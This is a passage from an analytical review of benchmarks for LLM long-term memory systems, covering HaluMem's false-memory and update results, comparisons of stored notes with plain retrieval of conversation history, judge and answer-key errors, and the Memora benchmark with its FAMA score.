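Subtracting a system's resistance score from 100% gives the share of distractors it stored, which can be compared with its recall. In the long version, MemOS stored 82% of the true facts and 71% of the false ones, while Supermemory stored 53% of the true facts and 63% of the false ones. In both versions, every system in the table except MemOS stored false details at a higher rate than it fully captured true ones. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a judge could mistake a correct note about Linda and Joseph for a partial match with the false one about Linda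 and Mark. Still, the results give little sign that these systems separate what the user said from what the assistant said.

Results from newer systems suggest that high recall does not have to come with low resistance to distractors. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares each new fact with related notes before saving it. On HaluMem's medium version, it captured 83.94% of the reference memories and resisted 69.68% of the distractors. On the long version, its resistance fell to 35.58%. This check catches only falsehoods that conflict with something already stored, so it would miss a false entry about a helpful brother in Marta's notes, which contain nothing that conflicts with it.

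In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether to store a piece of information, wait for more, search older notes or ignore it. Their best model reached 96.57% recall on the medium version of HaluMem, with a resistance of 19.18%. Their table marks lower resistance as better, while HaluMem defines higher as better, yet it copies HaluMem's own figures unchanged. If they calculated the score as HaluMem does, the model stored about four in five of the planted falsehoods. Its training rewarded notes that agreed with the dialogue, even if they repeated a false remark by the assistant.

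### Accuracy as a measure of invention

The same model scored 91.98% for accuracy, much like the invented example of Marta's session. A system can apparently store most of the assistant's false claims and still look almost free of error. The software in *MemGuard*, which stores facts, events and rules separately, has an accuracy of 89.53% on HaluMem but no published resistance score, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it avoids this kind of false memory.

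The original systems did much worse, with accuracy no higher than 61.86% in the medium version and 46.01% in the long one. Chen, Niu and colleagues say this reflects a high proportion of hallucinations. Accuracy is an average of full, half and zero marks, so a score of 60% does not mean that 40% of a system's notes were entirely invented. A system would score 50% if each of its notes mixed one true detail with one false one.

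HaluMem also reports target precision, which is the same average taken only over notes on subjects that the reference list covers. In the medium version, it ranges from 86% to 92%. Subtracting those notes from the totals shows that notes on other subjects scored much lower. Mem0 wrote 5,735 of these and MemOS 26,603, and both sets averaged about 14%. Memobase's averaged 4%.

These averages are surprisingly low. A note that the user asked about bleach should earn full marks under the written instructions, because the dialogue contains the question. The systems may invent information when a session offers little worth storing, or GPT-4o may have marked notes down because they were not on the list. The systems may also have merged new information with older notes, producing text that the current dialogue only partly supports, but such notes would usually lose only half a mark. Reading a sample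 of the notes would show which explanation is right. Until someone does, the low accuracy is weak evidence of how often memory systems invent things about users.

The score also depends heavily on the models used. MemGuard scored 89.53% with GPT-4.1-mini running the software and GPT-4.1 as judge. When its researchers switched to GPT-4o, the model in HaluMem's own runs, accuracy was 74.53% on a random fifth of the data.

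### Missed updates

Omissions outnumbered false entries by far when the systems had to change an old note. These are the results for the medium version:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 62.11% | 0.42% | 37.48% | 0.7% |
| Zep | 47.28% | 0.42% | 52.31% | 0.9% |
| Mem0 | 25.50% | 0.45% | 74.02% | 1.7% |
| Mem0-Graph | 24.50% | 0.26% | 75.24% | 1.1% |
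| Supermemory | 16.37% | 1.15% | 82.47% | 6.6% |
| Memobase | 5.20% | 0.55% | 94.25% | 9.6% |

Five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates, and the same five did so in the long version. The rate of wrong updates was under 2%, but Chen, Niu and colleagues caution that the systems made few updates at all. Mem0 made a change, correct or wrong, in 25.95% of cases, or about 810, and about 14 of those changes were wrong, an error rate of 1.7%. Supermemory made a change in 17.52% of cases and a wrong one in 1.15%, so 6.6% of its changes were wrong. *DeltaMem* (2026) includes a clearer case, a system called LightMem, which made no wrong updates but missed 92.57% of the updates it should have made.

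Even the last column probably understates the number of attempts, because the judge is instructed to class an update as missed if the system wrote a new note but left out something important. The missing part can be small. In one published example, the old memory says Martin Mark is considering a career change because of his job's effect on his health, and the update specifies his mental health. A system that kept the old note could count as having missed an update, even though nothing in its notes would be out of date. If Marta's assistant still has her on night shifts in October, it will give her useless advice, but HaluMem also counts this as one missed update.

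Some misses could also come from the search. For each update, the researchers retrieved the ten notes closest to the correct new version and asked GPT-4o to look for the change in them, so a correct note ranked eleventh would count as missing. Memobase limits the length of the returned text instead of the number of notes, and the researchers set that limit at 250 tokens, which may have contributed to Memobase's score of 5.20%.

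Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute most of the misses to extraction, since software cannot revise a note it never wrote. This fits MemOS, which had the highest recall and the most correct updates. But Supermemory made far fewer correct updates than Mem0 although their recall was almost the same, so how the software manages its notes must matter too. *MemTrace* (2026) examined Mem0's logs and found that deletions made up only 1.02% of all additions, updates and deletions.

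Some later systems are better at updating. Kang and colleagues' model got 94.55% of updates right in the medium version and missed 5.12%. But in *TRUSTMEM* (2026), a system trained to check each change to its notes still missed 48.64%. In the long version, Zhao and colleagues' software got 83.33% of updates right and 3.93% wrong, a higher rate of wrong updates than any of the original systems had. Those wrong updates were 4.5% of the ones it made, and a system that updates its notes more readily has more chances to introduce errors.

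### Wrong answers from good notes

None of the original systems reached 70% accuracy on the questions. MemOS came closest, with 67.23% on the medium version and 64.44% on the long one. The others scored between 35.33% and 55.47% on the medium version and between 28.11% and 53.77% on the long one.

Some of the correct answers result from near-empty notes. MemTensor's *HaluMem* page on GitHub lists scores by question type, including questions that call for abstention because the history contains no answer. In the long version, Mem0 scored 86.35% on these and 7.76% on plain factual questions. Abstention questions therefore accounted for roughly seven in ten of its correct answers. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) describes the same distortion in other memory tests, where 11% to 65% of responses marked correct were refusals, depending on the search method. Correcting for this reversed the ranking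 of methods on LongMemEval.

MemOS had far more notes to draw on and scored only 71.98% on the unanswerable questions in the long version. Similarly, GPT-4o was worse at abstaining when given retrieved text in ES-MemEval. But the answering instructions also differed, since those for MemOS and Supermemory let the model fill gaps in a memory with general knowledge, while those for the other systems told it to use only the memories.

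The systems with better notes also answered better, so Chen, Niu and colleagues conclude that errors in the notes carry over into the answers. They compared only a handful of systems, however, and later results weaken the pattern. Kang and colleagues' model stored nearly all the reference facts and made nearly all the updates, yet only 56.99% of the answers were correct, ten points below MemOS. In MemGuard, the notes covered about 90% of the facts and the search returned about 90% of what the questions required, but only 59.50% of the answers were correct. Both used GPT-4.1-mini to write the answers, while HaluMem used GPT-4o, so a weaker model may explain part of the gap.

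In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the reference memories themselves, so errors in extraction and updating could not lower its scores. The model correctly answered 64.0% of 1,438 questions about eight of the users in the long version. It scored 74.3% on plain facts, but 40.5% on questions that combine several facts and 34.4% on questions that require applying a known preference to a new situation.

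Some of the remaining failures are faults in the test. Fang and colleagues examined 97 questions about changes or combined facts that all five methods had failed. About half were genuine errors. In 34% of cases, the evidence cited in the data did not fully support the reference answer. In another 11%, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked an answer wrong even though it matched the reference answer word for word. HaluMem's original set-up also makes the test harder by limiting answers to five or six words while the judge treats any missing element as an omission.

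To find out which step fails, researchers have to trace individual answers. MemGuard did this on LoCoMo, assigning each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. When the system answered but should have abstained, 97.7% of failures began when it wrote the notes. When the history did contain the answer, 63.8% of failures began in the search. Assigning failures to the earliest step tends to raise the first figure, because a failure is attributed to a bad note even if a careful model would have ignored it.

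MemTrace also found frequent search failures in Mem0, a system called EverMemOS, and plain retrieval, partly because the search returned only ten items. But EverMemOS made very few extraction errors. The weakest step evidently varies between systems, and it is often the search, which HaluMem does not score separately.

Each question in HaluMem also comes straight after the session that first makes it answerable, so "long" refers to the amount of text, not the delay before a question. When Fang and colleagues repeated the questions later, using retrieval modelled on MemOS, accuracy fell from 47.8% to 40.1% after 80 further sessions, although fewer questions remained by then. When they instead filled the context window with recent conversation, accuracy collapsed within 40 sessions, once the relevant session no longer fitted.

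### MemTensor and GPT-4o

Six of HaluMem's nine authors work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, which came first in most of the comparisons. The paper does report MemOS's poor resistance to distractors, which was the lowest in both versions of the benchmark. But MemTensor is still likely to know best how to configure its own software, and the choice of measures suits MemOS. In the medium version, MemOS wrote 71,793 notes, about six for every fact worth storing. Surplus notes don't lower recall or the combined extraction score (F1), which pairs recall with target precision. In the long version, about 51,000 of MemOS's notes were on subjects outside the reference list, and none of them affected its F1 of 82.11%.

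GPT-4o refined the user profiles, answered the questions and graded the results. The 2026 survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* notes that agreement between an answering model and a judge of the same kind is not independent evidence of truth. Human annotators checked HaluMem's data, but that does not show that GPT-4o graded the results correctly.

Other memory tests give mixed evidence about such judges. In Causal Memory Policy, regrading the same 50 responses 20 times produced accuracies from 30% to 38%. The judge in *EvalMem* (2026) agreed with human graders in 96.7% of cases, and replacing it with GPT-4o changed average LoCoMo scores by at most 0.6 points. Grading noise could therefore change the order of Mem0, Mem0-Graph and Supermemory, whose answer scores in the medium version were within two points of one another. It is unlikely to explain the 32-point gap between MemOS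 and Memobase.

Other papers have repeated HaluMem's figures for the older systems with little further testing. Zhao and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, and MemGuard all reprinted them next to results for their own software, which ran on different models. The repeated figures come from a single set of runs. Fang and colleagues ran their own version of MemOS's retrieval, but they used a much smaller model and five retrieved notes instead of twenty, so their lower score neither confirms nor refutes the original.

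Zhao and colleagues report the highest share of correct answers among these later systems, 73.10% in the medium version and 70.75% in the long one. Their results for the long version combine two runs. They report a recall of 90.66% for that version but only 4,163 notes on subjects in the reference list. To reach that recall on some 12,300 facts, each note would have to contain nearly three facts, whereas in the medium version the same software wrote about two notes per fact. The long run may therefore have covered only some of the 20 users.

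## Stored notes compared with the original conversations

Most of the memory systems in HaluMem lost many details when they wrote their notes. Retrieval from the original conversations avoids that loss, although the search can still miss the right passage. Two studies from autumn 2026 support this approach. *Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined how longer sessions affect notes, and *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems with plain retrieval.

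### Longer sessions, fewer notes

Cai and colleagues took 60 questions from LongMemEval and joined neighbouring sessions in each question's conversation history, two, four or eight at a time. Joining eight at a time changed an average history from 48 sessions of 2,300 tokens to five or six sessions of 20,000. The text, questions and answers stayed the same. Two memory systems, Mem0 and MemU, then wrote notes from each version.

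Mem0 and MemU both wrote fewer notes as the sessions grew longer, and their answers became less accurate, though not at a steady rate. One question was how many days the user spent camping in the United States that year. The answer is eight, from five days in Yellowstone and three in Big Sur. Mem0 wrote 162 notes from the original sessions, then 97, 59 and 28 as the sessions grew. MemU's count fell from 478 to 18. With eight sessions joined, Mem0 had kept only the Big Sur trip and MemU only the Yellowstone trip, so neither could reach the right total.

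Mem0 stored three to five notes per session (its notes divided by the average number of sessions), whether a session had 2,300 tokens or 20,000. In a second published case, about hotel prices, it stored around four per session throughout. Mem0 seems to write a handful of notes each time it reads a session, however much the session contains.

Cai and colleagues attribute this to the model having to compress more unrelated material at once when it writes the notes, and to models' tendency to neglect the middle of a long text. The model also has to choose what to keep before anyone has asked a question that depends on the notes. If Marta asked about crushing tablets in the same session as the broken boiler and a television series, nothing at that point would mark the tablets as worth keeping. The choice was also erratic. A note that one user had bought a smoker (the kitchen appliance) survived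 in some of the longer versions but not in some of the shorter ones.

Joining sessions probably makes the task harder than it is in real use, since a real conversation of 20,000 tokens may stay on one subject. Cai and colleagues defend the design by citing an average of 5,400 tokens per request in real language model use. But that average is for requests rather than sessions, and it is closest to the version with only two sessions joined. The test also covered only two systems and did not include plain retrieval on the same joined histories.

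Notes can produce worse answers than the original conversations even when they preserve nearly all the facts. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) traced individual facts from conversations into the notes of several systems. MemoryOS preserved 98.4% of them without loss, PlugMem 79.6% and Memory-R2 72.6%. Yet MemoryOS still scored 2 to 6 points below a single search of the original text on LongMemEval. When the researchers looked at individual cases, they found facts split across several notes, mixed with unrelated information, or reworded so that they no longer resembled the question.

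### Threader

Cai and colleagues built an alternative called Threader, which never rewrites the conversation. It first cuts each session into segments that each cover one topic. A small language model is given the current segment and the next exchange, and determines whether the exchange continues that segment or starts a new one. Marta's tablets and her boiler would end up in different segments even if she mentioned both in the same session.

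Threader then stores three numerical representations of each segment's meaning, one each for the user's words, the assistant's words and both together. Assistants usually write more than users, so a single combined representation could mostly reflect a long reply and capture little of a short remark from Marta.

When a question arrives, one search by meaning and another by shared words produce a shortlist. Threader scores each segment on the list by its best-matching messages, and adds the verdict of a reranker, a model that reads the question and the segment together:

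score = α(m + βw) + (1 − α)r

Here m is the match in meaning, w is the match in words, and r is the reranker's score. α and β set their relative weights. On LongMemEval, the answering model receives the twelve highest-scoring segments in full.

With GPT-5-mini writing the answers, Threader scored 90.6% on LongMemEval. Among the memory systems, EverMemOS scored highest at 84.8%, followed by MemU at 71.6%, MemOS at 68.4% and Mem0 at 57.2%. With the smaller GPT-5-nano, Threader's lead over EverMemOS shrank to 2.6 percentage points (80.6% against 78.0%). Threader took 18 seconds to prepare 100,000 tokens of conversation, while Mem0 took 21 minutes and MemU took 41.

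The topic segments explain only part of this. When the researchers replaced them with fixed blocks of 500 tokens, Threader still scored 85.6%, slightly above every memory system. Keeping the original text and searching it well seems to matter more than where the software cuts it. There are two reasons to discount the lead a little. Cai and colleagues trained the segmenter on histories from LongMemEval's unanswerable questions and kept those questions in the 500-question test, although the segmenter learned only where topics change. GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, wrote the notes for the competing systems, and a stronger model might have kept more.

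### Six memory systems against plain retrieval

Zhou and colleagues tested six memory systems, none of them their own: MemoryBank, A-Mem, Mem0, LightMem, SimpleMem and HyperMem. These store information in forms ranging from short extracted facts to linked notes and facts sorted by topic. For plain retrieval, they searched the original history for single messages, the user's messages only, or messages paired with their replies, and supplied the ten best matches. In another condition, they supplied the full history, dropping the oldest text beyond 100,000 tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, wrote both the notes and the answers, which GPT-4o mini graded.

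The questions came from LongMemEval-S, the version with about 115,000 tokens per question, and from BEAM-100K, which has 20 conversations with 20 questions each. BEAM covers a wider range of abilities, including summarising, putting events in order, resolving contradictions and following the user's earlier instructions. Its judge gives partial credit based on a list of criteria. Zhou and colleagues first fixed the released grading code, which had left the question out of the judge's prompt.

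| Method | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| All messages, older search model | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| All messages, newer search model | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| User's messages, newer search model | 72.0% | 55.9% |
| Message pairs, newer search model | 63.8% | 53.2% |
| LightMem | 64.0% | 51.5% |
| HyperMem | 61.8% | 40.1% |
| Mem0 | 57.0% | 42.7% |
| MemoryBank | 56.2% | 53.9% |
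| A-Mem | 47.4% | 33.5% |
| SimpleMem | 46.4% | 29.0% |

On LongMemEval-S, LightMem narrowly beat a plain search of all messages when both used an older search model, MiniLM. Switching to a newer model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, raised the plain search's score by almost 15 points and put it ahead of LightMem. A new memory system's advantage over a weak search could therefore disappear when the search uses a better model.

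Better search could also improve results from stored notes, so Zhou and colleagues tested every approach with eight search methods and eight limits on the amount of text supplied. Plain retrieval still did best overall. With the newer search model and a limit of 1,000 tokens, its lead over the best memory system shrank on LongMemEval-S (73.2% against 69.0%) but grew slightly on BEAM (57.7% against 54.4%).

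A further test skipped the search and supplied the notes each system had written from the passages containing the evidence, to separate facts missing from the notes from facts the search missed. On BEAM, the original messages led to 77.7% correct answers, compared with 55.0% for HyperMem's notes and 59.1% for Mem0's. On questions about updated facts, the original messages scored 72.5% and Mem0's notes 32.5%. MemoryBank and A-Mem matched the original messages, but their best results with a real search were more than 20 points lower. MemoryBank also keeps the original exchanges next to its summaries, so its result is weak evidence about whether rewriting loses facts.

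Scores also depend on which model writes the notes. When GPT-4o mini wrote them, Mem0's score on BEAM rose from 42.7% to 54.2%, while HyperMem's fell from 40.1% to 34.7%. No system overtook plain retrieval, but neither model is close to the best available in late 2026.

Later models have not changed this result on LongMemEval-S. He and colleagues tested eleven memory systems with three answering models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and no system beat two rounds of retrieval with any of the models. In *LSREP*, Sonar (2026) reported that the author's own memory system, ICE v2, scored 43.0%, compared with 69.5% for plain retrieval. The gap was still 22 points when the history contained only the relevant sessions.

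Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, found that plain retrieval with a reranker came first among memory methods in six of seven comparisons, although its lead on LongMemEval was only 0.13 points. They also found that on LoCoMo, 4.39% of Mem0's 33,902 decisions about its notes were updates or deletions, and fewer than half of those changed any text. Turning off updates and deletions raised accuracy from 67.4% to 69.4%. However, Uddin and colleagues found no updates or deletions in LoCoMo for the software to handle, which weakens this result as evidence against updating.

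### Why full-history scores differ so much

The 22.2% that Zhou and colleagues measured for full history is far below other results on LongMemEval-S. *Stashbird* (Biringa, Yannul and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory system of that name, reports 59.8% with GPT-4o mini. An earlier study, *Reproducing LightMem* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports 60.8% with the same Qwen model that later scored 22.2%.

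| Test | Answering model | Full-history score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, October | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.2% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6% |
| Biringa and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 59.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, July, user's messages only | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.8% |
| Bao and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6% |
| Biringa and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 67.4% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4% |
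| He and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% |

The gap between the two Qwen3-30B results is probably due mainly to input length. In July the model received only the user's messages, about 19,000 tokens. In October it also received the assistant's replies, which brought the total to about 96,000. The July test left out 56 questions about what the assistant had said, but the model would still have scored 54% if it had failed all of them. The 100,000-token cap removed roughly the oldest seventh of an average history, too little to explain the rest of the gap.

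The judges also differed, with GPT-5.5 grading in July and GPT-4o mini in October. A harsh judge is an unlikely cause, because regrading the July answers with GPT-4o mini led to similar conclusions, and GPT-4o mini accepted 78.0% of the retrieval-based answers in October.

Prompts are harder to rule out as a cause. With the full history, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered about 98% of questions about what the assistant had said, but only 10.6% of the preference questions in Biringa and colleagues' test and 16.7% in Bao and colleagues'. Preference questions require a recommendation that suits the user, and an instruction to answer strictly from the conversation could make the model less likely to give one.

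The models tested by He and colleagues scored between 9.0% and 17.6% with no history, so Qwen3-30B gained little from its 96,000 tokens. That reflects one model's weakness on long input. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with the full history (84.0%) than with one search (82.0%), though two rounds of searching reached 90.0%. On MINT-Eval, a harder test of combining information and telling similar facts apart, Luna's 39.7% with the full history was the best result of any method. When the history fits in the window, a current model may need retrieval less than the October figures suggest, although it has to process the whole text again for every question.

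### Disputed scores

The highest published scores on LongMemEval and LoCoMo come mostly from companies testing their own products. Mem0's *ai memory benchmarks in 2026* (2026) lists 94.4% for Mem0 on LongMemEval and 92.8% for a rival, ByteRover. On LoCoMo, it lists 92.5% for Mem0 and 94.7% for Zep, along with ByteRover's own measurement of 75.1% for Zep. Mem0 warns that the LongMemEval scores come from different models, judges and search settings. Outside researchers have measured Mem0 on LongMemEval at 57.0% (Zhou and colleagues), 57.2% (Cai and colleagues) and 70.0% (Biringa and colleagues), using weaker answering models than a company would choose to showcase its product.

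Some published figures measure search results rather than answers. *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked*, by Vectorize, a competing vendor, points out that developers may report how often the search found the right document, which is always higher than the share of correct answers. For example, Threader's twelve segments contained all the necessary evidence for 93.4% of questions, while 90.6% of its answers were correct.

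LoCoMo's answer key also contains errors. According to Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), 99 of its 1,540 answers are wrong. One names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture caption mentions only a red sports car. Another gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". Zep lists other faults, such as a question about when someone went camping, although that person had camped in both July and August.

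A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 93.6% under strict grading. Zep's claimed 94.7% and the 94.4% reported in *Synthius-Mem* (2026) are both higher. If both scores cover all 1,540 questions, the systems either reproduced some of the answer key's mistakes or had a lenient judge. *Synthius-Mem* notes that Mem0 tells its judge to be generous.

The judge can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Penfield Labs wrote a wrong answer to each question that was on topic but left out the specific detail, and the usual judge accepted 62.8% of them. It rejected about 89% of answers with wrong names or dates. In *LazyMem* (2026), three annotators checked 3,768 grades on LoCoMo and found 294 errors, of which 293 were correct answers marked wrong. On LongMemEval, they found errors in 2.6% of grades. The *LazyMem* results are the better guide to ordinary scores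 because the answers came from real systems, whereas Penfield Labs wrote its answers to fool the judge. Such errors are too few to explain gaps of 10 or 20 points between notes and plain retrieval, but they could explain Bao and colleagues' lead of 0.13 points.

### What notes do better

Stored notes can reduce the amount of text a model reads to answer a question. In Zhou and colleagues' October study, LightMem used 700 tokens per question on LongMemEval-S, compared with 1,800 for a search of all messages. But writing the notes used 114,000 tokens, so LightMem would use fewer tokens overall only after roughly 100 questions. A-Mem used 2.7 million tokens and more than three and a half hours per history to write its notes, and then needed more text per question than the search did.

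Short notes also help when the answering model is small or its input must be very short. With Qwen3-1.7B, the best notes beat the original messages on LongMemEval-S at every input limit from 200 to 2,000 tokens. The larger models benefited only at the tightest limit. Notes might therefore suit an assistant that runs on a phone.

Plain retrieval scored higher than notes on most question types, including updated facts (88.9% against 79.2% on LongMemEval-S) and facts spread over several sessions (74.4% against 69.4%), both supposed strengths of notes. It also keeps what the assistant said, and on questions about those remarks Threader scored 98.2% and Mem0 42.9%. But any false remark by the assistant stays in the history too, and neither Cai and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested for the planted falsehoods that the systems in HaluMem readily stored.

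Memory systems did better at abstention, by 6.7 points on LongMemEval-S and 15 on BEAM. The LongMemEval-S difference is two questions out of 30. The BEAM difference is larger, but the top system there was HyperMem, whose notes supported the fewest correct answers when search was removed as a factor. As with Mem0 in HaluMem, a system with little useful information stored may abstain well because it seldom finds anything.

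The results on preferences support notes more convincingly. With GPT-5-nano, MemOS answered all 30 preference questions in LongMemEval correctly, while Threader answered only 19. A note such as "prefers quiet hotels" already summarizes a pattern across several remarks, whereas Threader leaves the answering model to find that pattern. With GPT-5-mini, Threader got 29 right, so a more capable model can largely make up for the missing note.

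Notes are also easier for users to correct than transcripts. A full archive keeps everything users have typed, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that storing raw history raises privacy concerns.

Deletion is harder with notes, because a note can outlive the conversation it came from. Stashbird deals with this by recording which messages support each stored fact. If P(r) is the set of messages supporting fact r, and the user deletes message d, the software updates the set:

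P(r) ← P(r) \ {d}

Stashbird removes a fact once no messages supporting it remain. If Marta had mentioned her night shifts in both January and February, Stashbird would keep the note until both messages were deleted. It passed the researchers' checks in all 263 deletion tests. It also ended with the right facts after all 20 sequences of updates, compared with eight when the researchers switched off this record-keeping. But they had fixed in advance which statements contradicted each other, so the test does not show whether Stashbird can detect contradictions on its own.

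Neither approach works well when one change alters other facts that depend on it. Bao and colleagues tested this with MEME, a set of questions about changing information. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.3% of such questions correctly when given all the relevant evidence and 48.2% when given the full history. It answered 3.7% correctly with plain retrieval and 9.2% with the best memory system.

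## Combining details scattered over months: Memora

Most questions in LoCoMo and LongMemEval need evidence from only one or two past sessions, but everyday questions can need far more. If Marta asks how much of this month's food budget is left, the answer depends on every purchase she has mentioned and on whether she has changed the budget. Uddin and colleagues built Memora, a test released in April 2026, around questions like this. With a three-month history, the average question draws on 28.4 past sessions and follows 14.8 updates or deletions.

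### Ten simulated users

Each of Memora's ten users has a profession, such as financial analyst or startup founder. A simulator plans each user's tastes (in films, books, music and travel), activities (such as food shopping, walking and drafting work documents) and goals (such as a budget) over a week, a month or a quarter. It saves the user's state before and after every session, and the reference answers come from this record. LLMs then write the conversations. Three LLMs check that each conversation contains the planned change and no extra facts, and human annotators check a 5% sample.

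| | Week | Month | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 155 | 615 | 1,991 |
| Additions, updates and deletions per user | 103 | 374 | 1,171 |
| Past sessions needed per question: average | 5.3 | 17.3 | 28.4 |
| Past sessions needed per question: maximum | 26 | 99 | 309 |
| Updates or deletions before a question: average | 2.7 | 8.8 | 14.8 |
| Questions | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Most of a session is unrelated to the user's life. In one published example, the user asks what "ephemeral" means, chats about mayflies and cherry blossom, and, near the end, mentions that they walked 10,254 steps that day.

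The questions cover three tasks. Remembering means reproducing current information, such as a to-do list after the user has added three items and later removed two. Reasoning means working something out, such as how the user's average step count over seven sessions compares with a daily goal of 7,500. Recommending means suggesting something that fits the user's current tastes. One user stops liking the director Nicholas Ray and later switches from James Stewart to Joan Crawford, so the assistant should suggest a Crawford film.

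Users announce these changes, for example by saying they no longer need to track a visit to the library. Memora therefore leaves out facts that users only imply and changes they never mention.

### Why most of the expenses are not enough

Suppose Marta sets a food budget of €400 for October and mentions purchases of €60, €45, €80, €35 and €70 in five different sessions. She has spent €290 and has €110 left. If the search finds the other four purchases but misses the €80 one, the model subtracts only €210 and gives a balance of €190, which is 73% too high. If she had also cut the budget to €350 and the search missed that message too, the true balance would be €60 and the model's answer would be more than three times that amount.

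A missing purchase does less harm in a list than in a balance. If Marta asks what she has bought, a list of four purchases out of five is still useful, and she may notice which one is missing, whereas a wrong balance doesn't show her that anything was left out.

The risk of missing a session grows quickly with the number needed. If a search has an independent 95% chance of finding each session, it finds all of them 77% of the time when it needs five, but only 24% of the time when it needs 28. These figures are only an illustration, because real searches tend to find or miss similarly worded sessions together. A fixed limit on results is a harder constraint, since software that returns ten passages, each from one session, cannot supply 28 sessions.

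The software could avoid this problem by keeping a running total in its notes, such as "has spent €290 of €400 in October". But it would have to update that note after every purchase, and most of the systems in HaluMem missed more than half of the updates they should have made.

### A score that penalises outdated facts

Ordinary accuracy scores check whether the right information appears in a reply. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, an account by the company that developed Memora with Arizona State University, points out that a reply can then score well even if it mixes a current preference with one the user has dropped. Memora therefore gives each question a list of facts the reply must contain and, where relevant, a list of outdated ones it must avoid. Forgetting-aware memory accuracy (FAMA) combines the two:

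FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA)),  λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)

MPA is the share of required facts present in the reply, and FAA is the share of outdated facts it avoids. N_presence and N_forget are the lengths of the two lists. Suppose a question has four required facts and two outdated ones, and the reply contains three of the required facts and avoids one of the outdated ones. Then MPA is 0.75, FAA is 0.5 and λ is 2/6, so

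FAMA = 0.75 − (2/6)(0.5) = 0.58

The penalty simplifies to the number of outdated facts in the reply divided by the combined length of the lists, here 1/6. A missing required fact lowers the score by more, 1/4. FAMA penalizes outdated memories fairly lightly, since a reply with all four required facts and both outdated ones still scores 0.67. An empty reply scores zero, so a system cannot gain by forgetting everything.

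*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) presents a rival test of forgetting and contrasts its exact text matching with FAMA's single score and LLM judges. Different failures can indeed get the same FAMA score. The reply just described scores 0.67, and so does one that omits one of three required facts but repeats nothing outdated.

Exact matching would be hard to apply to Memora's replies, though, because a reply can mention an old fact without relying on it. In the published film example, the assistant recommends *Mildred Pierce* because the user has been "leaning away from James Stewart". The reply correctly accounts for the change, but under the criterion it should not "reflect or mention" the preference for Stewart, so a judge who reads the criterion literally would take points off a good answer.

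Three LLMs judge each criterion and the majority decides. They agreed with human annotators in 88.3% of cases on a sample of 100 criteria. Half of the sample came from split votes, where agreement was lower, so the figure probably understates how often the judges are right overall.

### Memory systems and plain models

Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems and four models that received the full history, or as many recent sessions as fitted. These are the FAMA scores out of 100, with the four models in their standard mode:

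| | Remembering: week | Quarter | Recommending: week | Quarter | Reasoning: week | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 26.1 | 19.2 | 50.2 | 48.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 | 21.3 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.4 | 17.3 | 45.1 | 52.6 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 | 23.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
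| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 52.6 | 38.5 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| Memobase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| MemoryOS | 51.8 | 25.1 | 62.6 | 44.0 | 20.7 | 5.5 |
| Nemori | 65.1 | 33.8 | 52.8 | 41.7 | 18.7 | 6.5 |

The memory systems were much better than the models at remembering over a week, averaging 57 against 25. Over three months their lead shrank, with averages of 29 against 20, and Memobase scored below all four models.

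Scores on the reasoning questions were low throughout, and the best was LangMem's 30.0 over a week. Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference, and GPT-5.2 scored zero on the monthly reasoning questions with or without it.

On the recommending task, the models scored about as well as the memory systems, and higher on the quarterly questions. Uddin and colleagues say this is because many different suggestions can suit one user, and a model can infer likely tastes from whatever conversation is still in its context. The recommending scores are therefore weaker evidence of memory than the scores on the other two tasks.

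### The growing cost of outdated facts

To show the effect of outdated facts, Uddin and colleagues added up the scores on the three tasks, for a maximum of 300 points, and compared the totals before and after FAMA's penalty. For memory systems, the average penalty rose from 18.2 points over a week to 29.5 over a quarter. Their scores before the penalty also fell, so the penalty removed about 12% of their points over a week and 29% over a quarter. As a system runs longer, it accumulates more superseded notes and uses more of them in its replies.

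The penalty also changed the ranking of the systems. On the monthly questions, MemoryOS (112.8) and A-Mem (112.0) scored higher than Nemori (105.4) before the penalty. Nemori repeated fewer outdated facts and scored highest of the three after it, with 90.0 against 84.4 and 82.5.

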